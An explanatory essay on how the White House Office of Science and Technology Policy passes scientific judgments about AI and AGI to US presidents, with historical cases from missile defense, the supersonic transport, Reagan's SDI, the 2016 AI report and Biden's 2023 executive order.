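# The Office of Science and Technology Policy as a channel for AI advice to US presidents

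## What OSTP is and how its advice reaches a president

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. Congress created it in 1976, three years after Richard Nixon abolished his own science office. Its director, usually called the science adviser, helps set federal research priorities, coordinates the agencies that fund research, and tells the president what scientists know about a problem he faces. Arati Prabhakar held the post under Joe Biden from October 2022 to January 2025, and Michael Kratsios has held it under Donald Trump since 2025.

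In those years AI became an issue for presidents. Biden signed an executive order on it in 2023, and Trump issued a national strategy, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. Some of the decisions presidents now face depend on the scientific question of whether, and how soon, anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Given its formal role, OSTP is the natural office to ask. Whether its answer reaches the president depends on job titles and how documents are handled at least as much as on the law.

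### What the 1976 act asks for

Before 1976, presidents arranged scientific advice as they liked, and their successors often scrapped the arrangements. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview written for Congress, traces the boards and committees that came and went until the 1976 act gave scientific advice to presidents a basis in law. The act's text is now in the U.S. Code, in *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections that follow it. The director's main duty is to advise on the "scientific, engineering, and technological aspects" of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. The director must also advise the president on the science involved in areas of national concern, such as the economy and national security; evaluate the federal research effort; advise on research budgets; and help the president lead and coordinate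 federal research.

Another section makes the office a source of "analysis and judgment" for the president on major policies. It also instructs the director to gather and interpret authoritative information on developments and trends in science and technology, "both current and prospective". A reasoned forecast about AGI clearly fits that wording, but these provisions do not require a president to ask for the forecast or read it.

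The verbs in the statute (advise, evaluate, assist, gather) also mark the limits of the office. OSTP does not regulate or run laboratories. It can publish frameworks, such as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, which set out five principles for the design and use of automated systems, but companies did not have to follow them. To find out what an AI system can do, OSTP has to ask an agency, a university or the company that built the system. The government's own testing of AI models takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The institute received about $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), while OSTP received just under $8 million.

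### One person, two posts

The Senate must confirm the OSTP director. It confirmed Kratsios by 74 votes to 25 on March 25, 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. The president alone fills the second post, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, without a Senate vote. Congress cannot compel him to give it to the director. He can leave it empty or appoint someone else, in which case two people advise him on science in parallel.

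The adviser's access to the president depends on the second post. A statute can create an office and entitle its head to offer advice, but it cannot make a president meet with that person. An assistant to the president belongs to his personal staff and can advise him in confidence. Blevins writes that the role "may confer additional status and access". It also changes the adviser's position towards Congress, because administrations have argued that close presidential advisers are immune from compelled testimony. Several congressional committees, and the only court to address the point directly, rejected that argument.

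Prabhakar held both posts and sat in Biden's Cabinet; Biden was the first president to give a science adviser a seat there. Kratsios also holds both posts. The directors under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term held only the Senate-confirmed one. On paper, the assistant's title brings other powers, including management of the government's interagency science council, but Kelvin Droegemeier, the director late in Trump's first term, ran that council without it. In practice, the title mostly brings its holder closer to the president, and an assistant whom the president seldom calls may have no more influence than a director without the title.

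### Borrowed staff

OSTP's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $7.965 million, the same sum as in 2023, and the administration asked for no more for 2027. The House Science Committee puts the staff that this money supports at 24 full-time equivalents in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026. (A full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work for a year.)

Those figures understate the number of people in the office, because OSTP has always borrowed staff. Most are "detailees", civil servants whose home agencies lend them temporarily and normally keep paying them. Others come from universities, state governments and research centers under a federal exchange program, and a few are fellows, often recent PhDs, usually paid by scientific societies or foundations. In the latest breakdown Blevins gives, from February 2020, OSTP had 71 people, of whom 34 (48 percent) were detailees and only 25 were the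 office's own political or career staff. A staff list from October 2022, soon after Prabhakar arrived, had 136 names, when the office's budget documents accounted for between 33 and 46 full-time equivalents.

A director can therefore assemble an AI team quickly, without waiting for an appropriation, but the next director can let it dissolve just as quickly. Staff on loan bring current technical knowledge that a small permanent office would struggle to keep. They also have an employer to return to, and Blevins lists possible conflicts of interest among the issues Congress might want to examine. For longer studies, OSTP can call on the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center that had about 40 full-time employees in 2022.

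### The routes to the president

The most direct way to advise a president is in conversation. A science adviser who is also an assistant to the president can brief him in the Oval Office, answer his questions, and correct misunderstandings on the spot, which a document can't do. Other staff can keep the conversation off the schedule, sit in on it, or talk to the president after the adviser has left. Unless somebody takes notes, there is little record of a briefing beyond a calendar entry.

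Written advice normally takes a slower path, through the staff secretary, the aide who controls the paper going to and from the president. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024), which draws on interviews with people who had done or overseen the job, calls it the "last substantive control point before papers reach the Oval Office". The staff secretary judges whether a memo from OSTP is ready and whether the president needs to see it, then chooses which officials should comment. Jerry Jones, who held the post under Nixon and Gerald Ford, sent each proposal to its "natural enemy", so a Treasury paper went to the Commerce Department, and one from the domestic policy staff went to the budget office. If the opposing office could not defeat the idea, it was worth pursuing. The comments sometimes contradict each other, and the staff secretary's office has to reconcile them.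 The paper then goes to the president with a short cover note, and his decision or question returns to the people who wrote it through the staff secretary.

A memo can be stopped at the first of these steps, and its meaning can change at any of the others. The main danger for a forecast is being shortened, because a scientific judgment about AGI consists largely of conditions and probabilities, which are the easiest things to cut from a summary. Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page, Jones recalled, and the cover note could hold only a few sentences. Alonzo McDonald, a deputy chief of staff under Jimmy Carter, wanted two or three pages stating the issue, the recommendation, the degree of agreement and the deciding evidence. Long papers still reach the president sometimes. James Cicconi, George H. W. Bush's staff secretary, learned to hold a dense analysis of Middle East strategy until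 the weekend, when Bush read his papers alone on the porch at Camp David. Bush returned the papers Cicconi sent there with extensive notes in the margins.

Not every paper passes through this filter. In George H. W. Bush's White House, the national security adviser and some cabinet secretaries could take highly confidential matters directly to the president. That exception is much more useful to intelligence and security officials than to a science office, most of whose work is unclassified.

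Practice also varies with the president. Newsday (2025), in an Associated Press report from the first week of Trump's second term, compared the staff secretary's job to air traffic control and noted that its holder has traditionally been a neutral arbiter. Will Scharf, who held the job then, was a lawyer from Trump's own legal team, and he also gave advice. MS NOW's *Why Trump's White House executive order blitz stalled out* describes memos, published by The New York Times, in which Scharf explained to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, how several aggressive moves might backfire. It is unclear whether Trump read the warnings, and the same doubt applies to any technical memo sent to a senior aide. In 2026 Trump chose Scharf to be White House counsel from September 1, CBS News reported, leaving the staff secretary's job vacant.

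OSTP can use executive orders to put its views into the president's instructions. OSTP or another White House office writes a draft, and the staff secretary's office circulates it. The counsel's office checks whether the draft is lawful, while the budget office and the National Security Council staff comment on the parts that affect their work. Anyone on the circulation list can ask for a passage to be removed, and the official in charge of the draft decides which requests to accept. A dozen people may have handled a sentence based on a scientist's judgment by the time the president signs the order.

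The National Science and Technology Council is further from the president than these paper routes. Bill Clinton set it up by executive order in November 1993, with the president as chair and cabinet secretaries as members, but Blevins found that the president and cabinet-level officials rarely attend its meetings. OSTP staff and detailees do its work with agency officials, mostly below cabinet rank, in committees, subcommittees and working groups. Under Biden it had six committees, and a subcommittee on computing research included AI among its twelve program areas. The council has no appropriation, so agencies fund it, contributing about $18 million in 2018. It is good at finding out what each agency knows and dividing up the work. However, any agency in a working group can soften the wording of a joint document, and most of what the council produces is guidance for agencies, which the president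 may never read.

OSTP has more influence over the budget, where it takes part in four stages. It first collects the agencies' research priorities and writes a joint memorandum with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget. It then advises agencies as they prepare their requests, although it does not review the requests before OMB receives them. Next it sits in on OMB's reviews and comments on priorities. At the end it can still give its opinion, but the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the choices. The memorandum for the 2027 budget, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), was issued on September 23, 2025; Russell Vought is the OMB director. The government page *Office of Science and Technology Policy* describes the memorandum's five priorities as a means of keeping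 America ahead in critical technologies, including AI. Such guidance affects spending, and it can rank AI first without taking a position on whether AGI is near.

OSTP also helps run the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside advisers whose present line dates from 1990. The assistant to the president for science and technology co-chairs the panel, and OSTP supplies its staff. PCAST's reports can go to the president as the panel's collective view, which makes them harder for White House staff to rewrite than an internal memo. White House staff can still influence which subjects the panel takes up, and they can leave a finished report unread.

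### Three questions inside one

Companies and advisers define AGI differently. The phrase "nearly all" matters a good deal in the definition above, because a system could outdo most mathematicians and still manage an ordinary office badly. Two advisers who give the president dates for AGI ten years apart may agree about the technology and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

The question of whether AGI is feasible has three parts: whether anyone can build it, using present methods or ones that researchers could plausibly find; when they could do so; and how anyone would know that it was close or had arrived. The answers are largely independent. A scientist may be confident that AGI is possible but have no opinion on the date, and a company chief may name a year without naming any test that would show the forecast to be wrong. A sound feasibility judgment answers all three questions and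 gives reasons. The third answer allows a president to check the other two as evidence comes in.

Whether to restrict exports of the advanced chips used to train AI models depends mostly on the second question, about timing. If AGI is a few years off, denying a rival those chips now may determine who builds it first, and the lost sales are minor by comparison. If AGI is decades off, the rival has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may do little except speed that up.

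The stakes are higher when a president considers threatening to sabotage or attack a rival country's AI project before it reaches AGI. If AGI is impossible or very distant, the threat risks an unnecessary war. If AGI is close, a threat made too late is useless. The threat also needs a trigger that both governments can recognize, which is why the third question matters. Without an agreed sign that a project is nearing AGI, the rival cannot tell what it must avoid doing, and the president cannot tell when to act. To make such a threat sensibly, a president needs to know more than that AGI is coming soon.

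### How anyone could tell that a judgment arrived

An outsider can look for four kinds of evidence that scientific judgment about AGI reached a president, some better than others.

The best evidence that advice reached a president is a record of a briefing, such as a memo sent to him, a calendar entry, or notes of what the adviser told him. Even this proves only that the advice was delivered. A memo that comes back with the president's handwriting in the margin, as Bush's papers did when he returned them from Camp David, also proves that he read it.

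A text issued in the president's name, such as an executive order, a speech or a strategy, shows that a view survived the clearance process. It is weak evidence of what the president thinks, because staff wrote it and the president may have read only the title. An aide's account can add what documents leave out, such as who was in the room and what made an impression. But aides like to think they mattered, so an account that flatters the aide giving it needs support from someone who has nothing to gain from it.

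The president's own words are the best evidence of what he believes, or at least of what he wants others to think he believes, but they seldom show where he got the idea. If he says that AGI will arrive within a few years, he may have heard it from his science adviser, an intelligence briefing or a company chief. To trace the remark to OSTP, a researcher would look for a detail in it, such as a particular test or condition, that OSTP had put forward and the other sources had not.

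Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the papers that presidents and their staff create on official business belong to the public. These papers are the best evidence of the advice a president received, but also the slowest to appear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), none of them open until five years after a presidency ends, and a president can close certain categories for up to twelve years. The National Archives' *Presidential Records* lists confidential advice between the president and his advisers, or among the advisers, as one of those categories. A science adviser's private memo on AGI belongs to that category. Even after twelve years, a former or sitting president can claim a constitutional privilege to withhold a document.

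For Biden's papers, the first date is January 2030 and the second is January 2037. For papers from Trump's current term, the dates are January 2034 and January 2041 if he serves the full term. Records from his first term have been open to requests since January 20, 2026, according to the Trump Presidential Library's *Submit a FOIA Request*. Those records end in January 2021, before Biden's executive order and the AI Action Plan.

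Even these dates are now in doubt, because on April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not obey it. American Oversight, a watchdog group, and the American Historical Association sued, and on May 20 Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep preserving its records, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). American Oversight says the order binds the White House Office, the National Security Council staff and all advisers to the president.

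The government appealed, arguing that the duty to keep so many records burdens the White House and could chill honest conversation between a president and his advisers, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The concern has some merit, since an adviser may hesitate to write down an awkward forecast that will one day be public. But the act already keeps such advice closed for up to twelve years, and the staff system runs on paper, so advisers have to write a forecast down to send it through. Three appeals judges heard the case on October 16, 2026, and *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) reported that they sharply challenged the claim of private ownership. If the administration wins, Trump will own the papers that would show what his advisers told him about AGI, and he will be free to keep or destroy them.

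## Earlier science advisers on whether a technology was feasible

Papers that could show what Biden's advisers told him about AGI will not open until 2030 at the earliest. Older disputes over whether a technology would work are better documented, because the scientists involved testified before Congress or wrote memoirs, and the government eventually published some of their secret reports.

### Missile defense from Eisenhower to Nixon

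After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Dwight Eisenhower moved a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a forerunner of PCAST. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a critical study by two physicists, describes the committee's main purpose as providing independent technical advice to counterbalance the agencies' sometimes self-serving recommendations.

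One of those recommendations was for an antiballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Army wanted to deploy one within a few years. Eisenhower consulted PSAC, judged the technology inadequate, and refused. John F. Kennedy attacked that refusal in the 1960 campaign, but after he took office, his own science advisers quickly persuaded him that the technology still wasn't ready.

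Lyndon Johnson heard the same advice in 1967 and overrode it. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, opposed deployment and invited the past and present science advisers and directors of defense research to give the president their views. All but one argued against it. Despite this direct access, Johnson was not impressed, according to *Advice and Dissent*. The Vietnam War had weakened him, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful congressional committees wanted the system. On September 14 Nixon, then preparing to run for president, threatened to make its absence an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system aimed at China. In the same speech he cited the scientists' opposition to a heavier system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except John Foster, the serving director of defense research, had also opposed the light one.

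As president, Nixon announced a modified version, Safeguard, on March 14, 1969, mainly to protect American missile bases. PSAC's members almost unanimously thought it senseless, but the administration did not consult them until three days after the announcement. The administration then asked them to keep their views confidential, while allowing one member, Gordon MacDonald, to testify in favor of a limited deployment. According to *In War and Peace*, the memoir of Nixon's last science adviser (Stever 2002), Nixon let it be known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments.

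Former advisers were free to speak, and several testified in the Senate that even Chinese missiles could easily penetrate the missile defense and that building it could start a new arms race with the Soviet Union. Opponents came to stress the technical argument because they hoped it would persuade members of Congress across the political spectrum. This gives some support to Foster, who complained to senators in 1970 that scientists should keep politics out of their technical opinions. But the three scientists who testified for Safeguard in 1969, at the defense secretary's suggestion, did not try to rebut the technical objections.

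The administration wanted to cite the scientists by name even though it was willing to proceed without their advice. When senators asked David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, which independent scientists he had talked to, he named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later, Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky considered the deployment unwise on engineering, economic and arms control grounds.

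A year later Foster told the Senate that a confidential report by a group of scientists had found that the equipment would do what the Defense Department wanted. Two members of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the Senate to deny it. Goldberger then testified that the deployment was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle. The department published the report a month later. The group believed that a more cost-effective defense of the missile bases was possible, and had reached no consensus on whether Safeguard could protect the population against a Chinese attack. *Advice and Dissent* sides with the dissenters, but its account of these exchanges rests on Senate transcripts and the published report. The dissenters nearly won in 1969, when the Senate approved money for the first two sites only with Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking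 vote.

### The supersonic airliner

Public dissent had more success against the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner the government had been helping industry develop since Kennedy's presidency. The argument was about whether people on the ground could tolerate the noise and whether a plane quiet enough for them could make money; few people doubted that a supersonic airliner could fly.

Nixon had Richard Garwin, a physicist and member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, lead a review of the supersonic transport program. The committee's final report was dated March 30, 1969, according to the archive of Garwin's papers at the Federation of American Scientists. Nixon decided that September to continue the program, and the White House kept the report secret. In April 1970, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to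 leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". *Advice and Dissent* calls this an evident attempt to deceive Reuss about the report's conclusions.

Reuss had already forced the release of another review, which a committee that included the science adviser had completed eight months earlier. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) quote its finding that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the sonic boom intolerable. William Magruder, who directed the SST project, nevertheless told Congress that, in the considered opinion of the government's scientific authorities, there was no evidence of likely significant harm to the environment.

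Another advisory report misled by omission. It stated that noise suppressors could reduce airport noise to tolerable levels. But the government issued no report on the suppressors' weight, which would have been comparable to the aircraft's entire payload, a serious threat to its already doubtful economics. A president or senator who read only the published finding would have thought the noise problem solved.

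Garwin accepted an invitation to testify and criticized the SST in his own name, using publicly available evidence. He compared himself to "a lawyer who has many clients" and may work for one as long as he does not use another's confidential information. He had already taken a similar approach to missile defense in March 1968, when he and the physicist Hans Bethe published an article in *Scientific American*. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* describes the article as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels.

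Garwin kept the report's contents to himself, but his authority with Congress came partly from having led the review. A president could reasonably hesitate to confide in an adviser who might testify against him. But if an adviser keeps quiet, officials may use his name to defend a policy he thinks foolish. *Advice and Dissent* describes the dilemma as whether one is being asked to advise or to "legitimize", and acknowledges that an adviser who refuses to take part also deprives the government of his advice.

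Congress ended the program in 1971, and historians disagree about why. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the sonic boom and the citizens' movement that formed against it. Horwitch gives more weight to changing views of Concorde, the Anglo-French rival. Since 1962, the SST's promoters had used Concorde to warn that the United States would lose jobs and its leadership in civil aviation. In either case, Garwin was one influence among several. He could affect the outcome because the program needed money from Congress, so the president's decision to go ahead was not final.

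### The end of the science office

PSAC held its last meeting in the fall of 1972. The committee was to discuss how it could improve its relations with the president. Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the members on their way out. The physicist Luis Alvarez told him they had been fired.

On January 12, 1973, George Shultz, the treasury secretary and a special assistant to the president, told Stever that the White House Office of Science and Technology would close as well, and that the foundation would take over many of its functions. Over lunch the next day, Stever argued that the government still needed something like PSAC. Shultz and Roy Ash, the budget director, told him that this would not happen. Nixon announced the reorganization on January 26. Congress had 60 days to respond and did not act.

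Under the new arrangement, the science adviser had to send his advice through Shultz, and the old office's military work went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. After scientists complained, the administration formally appointed Stever science adviser in July and promised him direct access to the president and a role in classified security matters. He was still running the foundation, and many people doubted that anyone could do both jobs well.

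Stever agrees with the usual explanation, that Nixon was punishing scientists for opposing him on missile defense and the supersonic transport, as an immediate reason, but considers it simplistic as a full account. Eisenhower's science advisers worked mainly on defense and had almost no competitors in the White House. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council's staff grew and took over much of that work. The science office took on environmental and food questions, and later energy, where analysis was less likely to give a clear answer. The office's standing fell further during the Vietnam War, when Johnson and his political aides began to lose confidence in it.

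Stever served Nixon and may have wanted to play down the quarrel. But his explanation fits the missile defense dispute, in which Johnson had disregarded the scientists' advice before any of them had offended Nixon. If Stever is right, silence about Safeguard might have helped PSAC last longer without restoring its influence.

The replacement did not satisfy scientists either. In August 1974 the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to Gerald Ford's counsel that most people who had studied the new arrangements considered them insufficient (letter, Ford Library, 1974). Congress created OSTP two years later.

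### Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, Ronald Reagan announced on television that the United States would try to develop a defense against nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. Reagan's science adviser, the physicist George Keyworth, had learned of the plan less than a week earlier.

White House officials excluded Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, until five days before the speech, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. But according to a participant's account in SpaceNews, Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, showed him the text on March 19, four days before the speech. McFarlane wanted Keyworth to help coordinate the plan with scientists, especially Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, rather than to judge whether the idea would work. Several scientists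 came to dinner at the White House on the night of the speech.

Keyworth had, however, studied the general idea. Reagan first discussed it with him about two years before the speech, according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense* (1983). Keyworth then appointed a task force that included Teller and David Packard, the former deputy defense secretary. In that account, its members told Reagan early in 1983 that a missile defense seemed technically feasible. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*, Keyworth set up a panel of the White House Science Council to evaluate the possibilities, and its recommendations were "lukewarm".

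The two articles probably describe the same advice. A panel can believe that a weapon is possible in principle and still doubt that the country should commit to building one. Officials promoting the speech would have had good reason to pass on only the favorable half. If so, Reagan had received a lukewarm scientific judgment, but a public account included only the word "feasible" and left out the doubts.

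Several people may have persuaded Reagan to pursue missile defense. Teller had supported it since before Safeguard. Daniel Graham, a retired general, led a project called High Frontier, which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, funded. According to the project's report, existing technology could put more than 400 satellites into orbit to destroy Soviet missiles. Reagan also discussed missile defense with the Joint Chiefs on February 11, and *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes a small White House group turning that conversation into policy without any real debate. McFarlane urged caution, but Reagan's political advisers wanted a big new idea for his next defense speech.

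Reagan presented the idea as his own. Shultz, by then secretary of state, discussed whose vision it was in a memoir passage reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, and recalled that the idea had surprised him. The evidence suggests that Reagan already liked the idea, that people he trusted encouraged him, and that political aides decided when he would announce it. It does not identify any one person who persuaded him.

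Keyworth was included at the end, when McFarlane drafted the new passage with Keyworth looking over his shoulder. Keyworth later spoke with relish about how the speech had surprised the bureaucracy. Because he agreed with the president's aim, he had a role that Nixon's skeptical scientists had lost, but by then he could change little more than the wording. A White House scientific consultant told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that nobody in the administration had thought through the consequences.

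A longer technical debate might not have changed Reagan's mind. A few days after the speech, he said that "since we don't know how long it will take", the country had to start. By that reasoning, he could accept almost any scientific warning about the difficulty of the work and treat it as another reason to begin soon.

### The 2016 report on AI

Under Barack Obama, OSTP put a judgment on AGI in writing, and Obama repeated its main point in public. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, set out what the government expected from AI. OSTP led the work, holding five public workshops and collecting 161 written responses. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist serving in the office, co-chaired the interagency group that wrote the report.

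The report defined general AI as a future system that would appear at least as intelligent as a human in every kind of mental work, and concluded that it would not arrive "for at least decades". In the cover letter, John Holdren, the science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote that machines with broad intelligence equal to or beyond that of humans were very unlikely within 20 years, or before late 2036.

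The report attributed that forecast to a consensus of private-sector experts, with which the government's committee agreed. Researchers at OSTP's meetings had said that many deep questions remained unanswered and that there was no clear path to general AI. Yet the report also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" by 2036. A footnote gave a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away.

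There were good reasons to distrust early dates. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. A review of 95 AI forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. The report also cited a study in which technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. But that finding should have reduced confidence in late dates as much as in early ones.

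The report advised that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It recommended that the government deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. That argument is reasonable for safety research but does not hold for decisions that depend on timing, such as chip export controls.

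Reactions varied even among people who took the risks seriously. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because OSTP had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended long-term research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard objected to a passage likening AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew the comparison was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

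Obama discussed AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for an issue of *Wired* that Obama guest-edited. According to MIT News, they met at the White House, and the magazine published the interview online on October 12, the date on the report's cover letter. Obama described a future in which computers become smarter than people and conclude that people are not very useful. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016) quotes him as saying, "based on talking to my top science advisers", that this was still "a reasonably long way away".

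Presidents rarely name the source of a technical belief so directly. Obama's remark doesn't show which advisers he meant or whether they gave him a date, and he was talking about machines turning against people as well as about their intelligence. Still, it is good evidence that he had heard the science office's general view. Holdren was also an assistant to the president, and the forecast didn't threaten any project Obama had promised to build. The advisers had no reason to disagree publicly, because the president agreed with them.

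The advice that reached him was too conservative. Ten years later, AI systems prove famous mathematical conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 20-year forecast has another decade to run, and whether today's systems count as general AI depends on the definition, but "very unlikely" was far too confident and "at least decades" now looks wrong. The report was also mistaken about the route to general AI. It described a "broad chasm" between general AI and the specialized systems of 2016, and little progress in expanding specialized systems into general ones. Companies have since built systems with very broad abilities, starting from models trained mainly to predict the next word of a text.

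The report's list of milestones has aged better. OSTP had asked researchers how the government could recognize that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer: one system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method replacing several separate ones, and progress on particular technical problems. The main example of such a problem was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned from one task to other tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots now do all of these things. The example for the first kind of milestone, a robot that can do the full range of housework as well as a person, has proved harder to achieve.

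The interagency group was to track these milestones, update the list, and report regularly to senior officials. A president who received these reports could have revised the forecast as evidence arrived, without waiting for experts to agree on a new date. But the plan depended on the companies, which the report asked to tell the government about their progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon. The report also warned that monitoring could become harder if competition made the companies' laboratories more secretive.

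## Prabhakar's OSTP and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

Arati Prabhakar took over OSTP in October 2022, six years after the office had asked AI companies to tell the government when they were nearing a milestone. The following month, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed more than 50 federal bodies to work on AI. Journalists and officials have credited both Prabhakar and the president's political aides for the order.

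### Prabhakar's career and office

Prabhakar is an applied physicist who divided her career between government and Silicon Valley. It began with a fellowship in 1984 at the Office of Technology Assessment, which then gave Congress scientific advice (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). In 1993 she became director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that would later test AI models. From 2012 to 2017 she ran the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. She also spent 15 years as an executive and venture capitalist, and in 2019 founded a nonprofit, Actuate.

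In an interview on the White House website (2024), Prabhakar recalled that she got the call about the job in the summer of 2022 and that Biden himself interviewed her in the Oval Office very soon afterwards. She had a Cabinet seat and, as assistant to the president, what E&E News' *Her job* describes as a direct line to the Oval Office. She used that access to discuss AI, telling the Associated Press in August 2023, in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'*, that she had talked with Biden about it "several times". That is good access for a science adviser, though a chief of staff can raise a subject with the president several times in a week.

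The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, OSTP's best-known AI document of those years, owed little to Prabhakar, who arrived in the month it was published. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, credited Alondra Nelson and her team for it in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think tank event. Nelson, a sociologist, had led OSTP for much of 2022. Under the Blueprint's five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should also know when such a system is making a decision about them, and be able to turn to a human instead. These principles apply to a simple program that ranks job applicants as much as to a powerful chatbot, so Nelson's team could write them without taking a view on how capable AI would become.

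The people who worked on AI at OSTP had varied training. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint's principles, had left the government by the time Biden signed the order. Karen Kornbluh led the order's implementation, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. She was the principal deputy chief technology officer and directed the National AI Office, an OSTP office established by Congress. She had been an ambassador, a Treasury official and Obama's policy director in the Senate. That experience prepared her better for getting dozens of agencies to meet deadlines than for judging how far the methods behind ChatGPT could go, although scientists on loan from other agencies may have filled some of the gap.

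### The ChatGPT demonstration

Prabhakar showed Biden ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. By her account in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), they began with a fairly obscure legal case that Biden already knew. They had the chatbot explain the case as if to a first grader, then write a legal brief, then a song. The case was a good choice because Biden has a law degree and could judge the answers himself.

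TIME puts the demonstration six months before the order, which would be the end of April, but the figure may be rounded and could mean any date from late March to mid-May. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose 2023) reports that Biden also met privately with PCAST on April 4 to discuss AI, so the exact date would show whether the demonstration was his introduction to the subject.

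In the demonstration, one system handled several loosely defined tasks that nobody had built it to do. Researchers had told OSTP in 2016 that a widening range of such tasks would be a sign that general AI was approaching. Nothing in Prabhakar's account suggests that she made this connection for Biden. She recalled that he went straight to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing, and its implications and risks. She gave the Associated Press a similar account, in which he wanted to understand what AI was and how people were using it, and then turned to the consequences. He does not ask in either account how much more capable AI could become, or how soon.

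Deepfakes, as well as ChatGPT, made an impression on Biden. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. According to the agency's report, which Fortune (2023) published on the day of the signing, these fakes led Biden to make the labeling of AI-generated content a priority. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden had described watching a convincing deepfake of himself, and that the experience had been "catalyzing". The order told the Commerce Department to find ways of labeling and detecting such content, and no other part of it can be traced so clearly to something the president saw.

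The Associated Press report mentioned superhuman AI only in describing a *Mission: Impossible* film that Biden and Reed watched at Camp David one weekend. In the film, a sentient AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

### From company promises to an executive order

Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling aides, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden believed that the government had responded too late to social media and that young people were suffering as a result. That belief gave his staff a reason to act quickly that did not depend on forecasts about AI.

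As a first step, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the chiefs of leading AI firms to the White House in May 2023 and asked for voluntary commitments. By Buchanan's account, White House staff then worked with the companies on the terms, and the companies agreed to a set of commitments in July. They promised to have independent testers look for flaws in their systems before release, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to test for security threats, bias and discrimination, and to publish a report on each major system. Seven companies signed at first, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more joined in September.

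Prabhakar supported the commitments but thought they were insufficient. She told the Associated Press in August that market realities limited how far any single company could go, and that the government had to meet its own responsibilities. In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), she told a House subcommittee on September 14 that the commitments would be a "bridge to regulation" and that the administration was developing an executive order.

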